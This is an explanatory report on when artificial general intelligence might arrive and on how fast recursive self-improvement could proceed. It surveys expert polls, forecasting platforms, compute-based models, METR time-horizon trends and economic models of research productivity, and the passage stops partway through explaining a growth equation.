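# Whether AGI could arrive around 2040, and why recursive self-improvement might be slower than expected

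## AGI, self-improving AI and the idea of an intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. As of December 2026, nobody has built it. Forecasters give different dates for its arrival partly because they disagree about what counts as "roughly all" and whether the AI must be as cheap and reliable as a person. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

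Designing AI is intellectual work, so an AI that is good enough at it can help build a better AI, which can then help more. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. AI companies tend to use the term more narrowly. *When AI builds itself*, a mid-2026 essay from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses it only for a system that designs and develops its own successor entirely on its own. Fortune (2026) describes the same ambition at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as needing "little human intervention". The broader sense, in which people may still take part, is more useful for questions about speed, because the loop can accelerate before people leave it. An intelligence explosion is the extreme case, in which self-improvement feeds on itself strongly enough to raise AI capability enormously in a short time.

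### Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky

The argument for an intelligence explosion dates from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that some later quotations drop.

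The first half of Good's argument is hard to dispute, since skill at designing machines is part of the definition. But an intelligence explosion does not "unquestionably" follow, because each machine may design one that is only slightly better, and may take a long time to do it. If each generation adds half as much as the one before, the gains never add up to more than twice the first one, however many generations follow. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

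Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name, the "singularity", at a NASA symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) took the word from a remark by John von Neumann about accelerating technology and tied it to greater-than-human minds. Vinge meant a point past which we cannot foresee events because existing ways of understanding the world stop working, which does not require any quantity to become infinite. He described four routes to it, which were AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how the singularity could fail to happen, with hardware no longer improving because nobody manages to automate the design work that further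 improvement needs. Whether the last parts of that work can be automated is still one of the main points in dispute.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, shifted attention from the intelligence explosion itself to the mechanism behind it. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) used the phrase "seed AI" for an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. He described human culture as weakly self-improving because it improved enormously while the brains producing it stayed much the same. A seed AI would be strongly self-improving, since each gain would also improve its ability to make further gains. Yudkowsky wrote that human programmers would do nearly all the useful work in the early stages, and that the history of culture could not show whether later improvement would be faster or slower than exponential.

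A decade later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed the gap in Good's argument as a question about returns, namely how much thinking ability an AI gains from a given amount of thinking about how to improve AI. He compared this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies down if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron and runs away if it leads to more than one.

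Today, AI self-improvement runs through companies, where thousands of copies of one model help staff build the next, rather than through a lone program rewriting its own code. Most published research on self-improvement covers something more limited. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside test. The scoring is usually automatic, and people audit the results.

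### Four claims

Discussions of self-improving AI often run together four claims:

1. AI helps with AI research.
2. AI does all of AI research.
3. Progress then keeps accelerating by itself, with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computing power.
4. Capability rises without practical limit.

An imaginary laboratory shows how these ideas differ. It has a fixed stock of chips, and its only job is to keep halving the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Suppose that AI writes all the code and runs all the trials, while people decide which ideas to test. AI helps a great deal, but the work still can't continue without the staff.

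If AI made those decisions too, research would be fully automated and would no longer need the staff. Progress could still slow down if good ideas became scarce faster than the AI researchers improved. For example, the first halving could take one year, the second two years and the third four.

If the halvings instead take a year, six months, three months and so on, progress accelerates with nothing added from outside. Ten halvings take just under two years and cut the computing power required about a thousandfold. The laboratory then reaches the most efficient method possible, and improvement stops.

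Good moves from automatic design to an explosion in a single sentence. In *Self-Improving AI* (2007), J. Storrs Hall objects to a similar jump. If people can, given enough time, build an artificial mind equal to their own, that mind could build another at the same level. It does not follow that the mind or its makers could keep improving themselves without limit.

The evidence for the four claims is very uneven. AI companies' own records leave little doubt that AI now helps with AI research, but it does not yet do all of it. Anthropic writes that full self-improvement has not happened and is not inevitable, and that for now its evidence points towards a future in which AI does most of the work while people set directions and judge results. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its models' reputation, but here it is admitting a limit to what they can do. The other two claims are about a situation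 nobody has observed.

### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its core is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. Companies build frontier models in stages, and AI can contribute to every stage.

In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts each next word or piece of a word in an enormous amount of text. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the network's parameters to make the right answers more likely. A large run uses many chips for weeks or months. AI can filter the text, write and repair the software, and monitor the run for faults. In one case Anthropic reports, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else, and in about two hours it traced the crashes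 to an obscure debugging setting, a task that would normally have taken two or three days.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a checker scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to high scores. AI can create the tasks, write the checks and judge the attempts, though a weak judge reinforces bad behaviour.

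Alongside these two stages, researchers constantly run experiments. They try ideas on small models first, because a full-sized run is too expensive to risk on an untested idea, and use the ones that work in the next big model. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of its own laboratory, sorts the work of the company's coding agents (AI systems that write and run code by themselves) into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August their use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what they wrote.

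A successful experiment often yields what Anthropic calls a compute multiplier. Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, gave an example in its November 2026 presentation to investors, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) transcribed. If a model of a certain intelligence takes 100 units of computing power to train, a fourfold multiplier lets the company train the same model with 25, or use all 100 to train a better model that would previously have taken 400. Such multipliers raise algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little computing power a given level of performance requires.

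Finally, the company runs the model, which uses computing power for each answer. AI can write faster software that gets more answers out of the same chips. Copies of the finished model also do research for the next one, completing the self-improvement loop. This research requires chips that could otherwise be used to serve customers, test ideas or train the successor.

### Two yardsticks

The most widely cited scale for measuring how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes to do it, that the model is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%.

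METR first establishes how long each task takes a skilled person, by timing people or by estimating. The tasks are mostly software and research problems, and in January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 to 228. Each model then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and either passes or fails. Longer tasks are harder on the whole, so the success rate falls as human time rises. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the last step is to fit a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape, to success against the logarithm of human time. One way to write the curve is

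p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls off, and H is the 50% horizon. When t equals H the formula gives exactly one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter: if β were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a 3-hour horizon at 80%.

A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish its work in minutes, and the figure does not mean that it can do half of all jobs of that length. METR (2026) put the usual uncertainty at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for the strongest models, because few of its tasks were still hard enough to test them. Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.

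The other yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Any single benchmark (a standard test for AI) is useful only for a while, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near the maximum, so the index combines many tests. It assigns each model one capability number and each test a difficulty and a steepness, and assumes that a model's score depends on its capability minus the test's difficulty, again along an S-shaped curve. A computer then finds the numbers that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that took different tests can still be compared through other models that took both tests. Like degrees Celsius, the scale has no natural zero, so it can show that one model is ten points ahead of another but not that it is twice as capable.

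### What AI can do in late 2026

The leading models work as agents that take a goal, write and run code, use other software and delegate parts of the job to copies of themselves. By Anthropic's account, Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours two years later. METR then estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what its tasks could measure, and stronger models have followed. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Brown, Mythos got Claude running on a new family of chips in three days with almost no human help, a job that used to take dozens of engineers months. The models are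 weaker at choosing what to work on, and they still need human guidance. In the six months to July, people at OpenAI intervened at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

### Three questions

The main questions are when AGI will arrive, how fast AI will improve afterwards, and how capable it could eventually become. This report uses 2040 as its reference date, though several prominent forecasters now expect AGI well before then. The date already depends partly on self-improvement, because AI that speeds up research today brings AGI closer. Once AI can do all the research, it might set off an intelligence explosion, or scarce ideas, slow experiments or a shortage of chips might hold progress to a pace people could follow. Physics and mathematics set some limits on any machine, but the important question is how far above human ability those limits are. They don't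 determine the speed of progress, since AI could take decades to approach a high limit or reach a low one within a year.

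## How forecasts of AGI are made, and the case for a date around 2040

Forecasters use four main methods to put a date on AGI. They survey experts, pool the predictions of many forecasters, estimate how much computing power AGI would need, or extend a trend in what AI can do. Most published forecasts combine several of these methods with the forecaster's own judgement. In the early 2020s, surveys and computing-power models mostly gave 2040 or later. Forecasts from late 2026 rely on trends instead, and some give 2027 or 2028.

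### Expert surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. It asked people who had published at leading AI conferences nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and another survey followed in December 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents. Its main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of this by 2047, assuming that science continues without major disruption. In the 2022 survey, the corresponding date was 2060.

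Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves into one. Both steps involve judgement calls. For example, if half the respondents were certain of 2030 and the other half of 2100, the average of their curves would jump to 50% in 2030 and stay there until 2100, so one extra respondent on either side could decide whether the median was 2030 or 2100.

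The wording of the question matters even more. AI Impacts also asked about "full automation of labour", when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so the two dates should be close. In 2023 the combined answer for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for tasks. Many respondents evidently did not base their dates on a settled picture of the future.

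Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that only 21% of the researchers who received the survey in 2016 answered it, and only 17% in 2022. Only 45 of the 740 people in the 2022 round had also taken part in 2016, so a change in results from one round to the next may partly reflect a change of respondents.

Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone good at predicting it. In the December 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize), was about 2054. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. This doesn't mean the researchers' dates for AGI are also 28 years too late, because AI improves fastest where success is easy to check, and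 it is unusually easy to check in mathematics. Still, their record is a reason to suspect that 2047 is too late.

### Forecasting platforms and panels

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a probability for a future event. Its combined forecast gives more weight to recent submissions. Questions need precise conditions so that they can eventually be settled. The question on "weakly general AI" requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test (convincing judges that it is human), score at least 90% on a test of ambiguous sentences, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT (an American school exam), and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from under 100 hours of play. A stricter question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, score highly on a broad set of exams and on programming problems, and use a robot to assemble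 a detailed model car from written instructions.

A Metaculus forecast gives the date when AI is expected to meet the last of a question's conditions, which may have little to do with AI's economic importance. A system that did most office work could fail the stricter question because it was clumsy with small parts, and a system that couldn't hold any job could pass the weaker one. The platform's forecasts have still changed a lot. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, predicted 2041 for weakly general AI on Metaculus in 2020. By October 2022, the site's median was 2028.

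Groups with good forecasting records can also disagree widely. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares several forecasts from around the end of 2022. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 1%. Samotsvety, a group of highly rated forecasters, put it at 31%. The two groups defined AGI differently, but that can hardly explain a thirtyfold gap.

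The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the top quarter of its experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the bottom quarter gave 30%. In the panel's best-known result, the institute first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But it had asked them what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for reality. An expert could be sure that the scenario was wrong and still expect 23% of the panel to choose it. The institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to a note in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

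In spring 2026 the panel predicted when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. All three groups expected the 80% time horizon to reach only three to three and a half hours by the end of 2026. According to Todd, it had already passed three hours in April.

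Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, scored many such forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were closer, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd also underestimated progress. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 94% in September 2026. These results cover test scores and revenue over a short period, and most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now.

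### Models based on computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published "biological anchors", the most influential model of this kind. It starts from a guess that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 computer operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person who learns for that long uses about 10^24 operations. Repeating all of evolution, including the activity of every animal's nervous system, might take 10^41. Cotra's model also includes several estimates between these two, based on how much training a neural network about as capable as the brain would need.

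She weighted these estimates to get a probability that each amount of computing power is what training transformative AI (AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution) would require. She then projected how much computing power the largest training run could use each year, given spending, chip prices and improvements in algorithms. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the chance that developers can afford the required amount by then. The model gave about 8% by 2030 and a median of about 2050.

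The result depends heavily on how the estimates are weighted, since the lowest and highest differ by a factor of 10^17. A comparison with the brain also can't show whether developers have the right training method. By 2023, companies had used more than 10^24 operations to train models without producing AGI.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, partly because she now required less of the AI. She thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, and that much of this research consists of short tasks with quick feedback, which take less compute to train for. AI had also improved faster than she expected. She has since moved her forecast much earlier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, now at METR, as saying that some evidence, taken at face value,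 implies extreme superintelligence within a year.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

METR's time horizons allow a simpler forecast. It needs a starting horizon, a target and a doubling time, the time AI takes to double the length of task it can do:

years to target = doubling time × log₂(target / starting horizon)

Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in April 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, so reaching it from 16 hours would take almost exactly seven doublings. In METR's long-run trend since 2019, the horizon has doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a 2026 analysis, found a doubling about every three and a half months among newer models, so a doubling time of four months would roughly continue the recent pace. A doubling time of 12 months would be a marked slowdown.

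A 50% success rate is a poor basis for replacing anyone with AI, so the table also gives dates for 80% success. The starting point for those dates is four hours, the figure Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives for Mythos Preview.

| Doubling time | One-year tasks at 50% success | One-year tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | August 2028 | April 2029 |
| 7 months | May 2030 | July 2031 |
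| 12 months | Spring 2033 | Spring 2035 |

None of these dates is near 2040. If horizons doubled about every two years from now on, they would not reach one-year tasks at 50% success until 2040.

But the calculation assumes that a one-year horizon amounts to AGI, and nobody knows whether it does. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, used time horizons to date a less demanding milestone, the full automation of coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that the right horizon is unclear even for this milestone, and that no finite horizon may be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, and use AI revenue as another check.

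The sum also assumes a constant doubling time. Many forecasters think doublings will get quicker, because an AI that can plan and correct its own mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a reader of Todd objected that a junior programmer who can handle a feature lasting several weeks can't automatically lead a project lasting years. METR's tasks can't settle the question, because the longest takes a person about 30 hours, far short of a one-year horizon.

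AI may also take a long time to get from completing long test tasks to doing a whole job. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how long. He assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 170 days, and so expected AI to manage one-month tasks at 80% success in about four years. He added about two years to automate research engineering, and between three months and a year and a half to automate the rest of AI research. This gave a 45% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2033. His trend implied that in April 2026 AI would succeed half the time on tasks of about six hours. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours at that success rate, so the early part of the forecast was too slow, but his estimates for the later steps are still guesses.

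The biggest omission may be the difference between test tasks and real work. METR needs tasks that it can score clearly, while much real work has vague goals and depends on things that only insiders know. Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real research tasks on which AI succeeds 80% of the time. He estimates about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the AI's favour for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, task length would have to double almost 13 times to reach a working year. That would happen by early 2031 if it doubles every four months, by spring 2034 if it doubles every seven months, and by late summer 2039 if it doubles every 12 months. The starting point can therefore matter as much as the speed of progress.

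### How the best-known forecasts moved

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes month by month how automated AI research might lead to superintelligence. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a similar account he wrote in 2021, covering the years up to 2026, turned out to be roughly right.

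When *AI 2027* was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive (the mode), but they never said it would probably arrive that year. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance, were later. For example, if 2027 has a 20% chance, 2028 and 2029 have 15% each, and the other 50% is spread over later decades, the mode is 2027 and the median is the end of 2029. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the medians at publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median had been about 2050 in early 2020, and Lifland's had been 2060 in 2021.

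Progress during 2025 was slower than in the scenario, and the forecasters moved their dates later. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. The AI Futures Project had also rebuilt its model. *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier version had, largely because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Some newspapers compared the old mode with the new median, which made the delay look larger than it was.

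Forecast dates began to move earlier again in spring. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The dates moved slightly earlier again in August.

The sharpest change came in November 2026, after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%.

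All of the authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define it as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their estimates come from several calculations:

- Research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, reaches the required level in July or September 2027 if it keeps improving at the recent rate.
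- An exponential fitted to reports by AI company staff of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- Anthropic's figures for the share of its research tasks that AI has automated point to late 2027.
- The project's full model gives February 2027 if the authors keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, and a later date if those futures must also show a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

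These results agree closely, but they aren't independent. Most of them rely on what happened in 2026, much of it at one company, and if that year was unusual they will all be wrong in the same direction. Mother Jones notes that Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report, so outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Zvi's blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*, which is broadly sympathetic to the shorter dates, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

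Some observers who had been more sceptical have also partly changed their minds, according to Mother Jones. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) cites experts who say that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the *AI 2027* forecast first moved later by a few years and then moved earlier by more than that. A careful forecast can change that much because a small change in the assumed rate of acceleration shifts the date a lot.

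### Why AGI might still take until about 2040

The best argument for a later date is that progress so far has depended on growth in computing power that can't continue. The computing power used for research and training has grown roughly three- to fourfold a year. A company that spent 50 billion dollars a year and tripled its budget annually would pass a trillion dollars after three years. Better chips account for part of the growth, but new data centres need power stations and grid connections, which take years to build. If AGI doesn't arrive during the present build-up, developers may have to rely on slower gains in efficiency for a long time.

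Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what such a slowdown would do. In their model the time horizon, Y, depends on the computing power used for training, C, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A. Algorithms improve according to a standard economic equation for research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the computing power used for experiments, λ is how strongly research responds to it, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Because β is above zero, each improvement makes the next proportional improvement harder. Algorithms can keep improving at a steady percentage rate only if E keeps growing, and their rate of improvement settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Slower growth in computing power therefore slows AI progress both by limiting the size of training runs and by slowing improvements in algorithms.

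Both time horizons and computing power grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. From this, Whitfill and colleagues derive that the growth rate of horizons is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. If computing power grew at half the rate, horizons would take twice as long to double. They tested part of their model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models whose versions differ in size but share the same algorithms. Horizons rose with training compute along nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, as their model predicts, but levelled off slightly at the top. Whitfill and colleagues describe this evidence as limited.

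They used OpenAI's projections of future computing power, in which growth slows after about 2028. With that slowdown, AI reaches a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for an 80% success rate is seven years. Harder targets are delayed longer because more of the progress they require is still left to make when the slowdown begins.

The same rule can produce a date near 2040. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at four hours and doubles every seven months until the end of 2028, when it reaches about 105 hours. If computing power then grows at half its earlier rate, one-year tasks arrive at the end of 2033. If it grows at a quarter of that rate, they arrive at the end of 2038, and at a fifth, in mid-2041. A forecast of 2040 by this rule therefore requires growth to fall by three-quarters or more before AI gets close to one-year tasks.

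There are two serious objections. First, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, the model treats experiment compute as the only input to better algorithms, which rules out AI researchers speeding up progress without more chips. If AI is speeding up research at Anthropic as much as METR estimates, this assumption is already failing. Horizons also began to grow about twice as fast in 2024 without a matching rise in spending, which doesn't fit a strict link to computing power. Second, the money may last longer than sceptics expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but according to Todd they had reached $100 billion by July.

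A separate argument for a later date is that AI may lack an ability that current methods can't supply. The usual example is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. A new employee gradually picks up how an organisation works, while today's models mostly rely on rereading written notes. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists this among the reasons AGI could be late, along with a possible shortage of computing power from about 2028. Progress might also slow near the top of the human range, because there are fewer examples to learn from there and AI already needs far more examples than people do. If AGI requires a discovery that might take a year or 15 years, trends in existing abilities can't show when it will arrive.

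Few of the prominent forecasters who publish dates now give 2040 as their median. Alexander's own forecast is a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Interpolating between the last two figures gives roughly a one in three chance that AGI comes after 2040. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that he and Lifland disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about human-level AI, not about how fast scores will rise. Someone with Erdil's view can therefore accept all the benchmark records of 2026 and still forecast a late date.

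Naam's data are the most concrete evidence for caution about the progress of 2026. They show a large gap between tests and real work, and at OpenAI the 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the test trend would predict. But people give AI harder tasks as it improves, which can hold down its success rate. Part of the gap may also come from how human times are measured. METR times people who have general skills but don't know the particular project, and an insider might do the same task up to ten times faster. That wouldn't explain the whole gap, which Naam finds is more than thirtyfold. Even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, so the size of the gap matters less than whether AI's horizon on real work keeps growing slowly, which five months of data can't show.

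### Different milestones, different dates

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people forecasting different things under similar names.

| Milestone | What AI must be able to do | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replace the best human AI researchers | 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
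| AGI, in Alexander's sense | Do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 | Astral Codex Ten |
| High-level machine intelligence | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 | AI Impacts, 2023 |
| Full automation of labour | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2116 | AI Impacts, 2023 |

A Superhuman AI Researcher need not be an AGI, since it might be excellent at AI research and poor at law or teaching. The AI Impacts questions cover physical work, which requires capable robots, and set a condition on cost. Neither belongs to AGI as AI that can do roughly all intellectual work. (The year in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, belongs to a policy proposal and isn't a forecast.)

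AI may also be able to do a job years before it is used to do it, because companies must adopt it and regulators must allow it. Astral Codex Ten gives a 50% chance that less than ten years will pass between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. Adding ten years to Alexander's median of 2034 gives about 2044, so the same view of the technology can give a date before or after 2040, depending on whether the date marks when AI can do the work or when it is doing it.

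Different definitions of AGI don't fully explain why forecasters give different dates. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks is harder than doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs, so it should happen later. Yet Lifland and colleagues give the harder milestone roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while Alexander's median for the easier one is 2034. They also disagree about how quickly AI is improving and how much it will speed up its own development.

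## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Good's argument doesn't specify how much better each new machine would be than the one that designed it. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers added the premise that when designers become more intelligent, their ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion. On this premise, if people build an AI that is 10% more capable than they are, that AI can build a successor that is 10% more capable again, and so on. The gains compound, and after 25 generations the latest AI is almost eleven times as capable as the people who built the first one. Chalmers did not treat the premise as certain, and he named diminishing returns as one way the argument could fail.

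Another philosopher, David Thorstad, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that we have little reason to expect such growth. One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

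Better designers and harder problems push in opposite directions, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence that research gets harder over time comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms. They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. Productivity was falling everywhere they looked. Their main example is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the time of their study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

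Machine learning shows a similar pattern. A 2020 thesis by Tamay Besiroglu, described in Matt Clancy's newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, compared the number of authors publishing in several areas of machine learning with progress on standard benchmarks. The number of authors rose, but progress did not visibly speed up.

These findings seem to favour Thorstad, but the chip figures can also support the opposite conclusion. Over roughly four decades, transistor density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers required doubled only a little more than four times, so each doubling of researchers went with nearly five doublings of density. If chips had been doing the research, with twice the density supplying twice the researchers, the supply of researchers would have grown much faster than the need for them. In the US economy as a whole, by contrast, Bloom and colleagues found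 that a doubling of research effort brought only about a third of a doubling in productivity. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but only in chips did this happen slowly enough for a self-improving technology to keep accelerating.

A toy model in Eth and Davidson (2025), *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, shows the boundary between self-improvement that speeds up and self-improvement that fades. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers double the AI's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows.

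Now suppose that the number of papers required rises more slowly, from two to three and then to four and a half. The doublings take two months, one and a half months and just over one month. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Each doubling is harder than the last in both versions, but progress accelerates if the work required grows by less than a factor of two each time, and slows down if it grows by more.

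### The growth equation

Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced in 1995. It helps to explain why economic growth stayed roughly steady through the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew enormously. Whitfill and colleagues used a version of it to study slowdowns in computing power, with experiment compute as the only input. In its general form the input is research effort of any kind:

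dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising.
- L is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. Changing it makes progress faster or slower but cannot turn fading progress into accelerating progress.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra effort helps at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.
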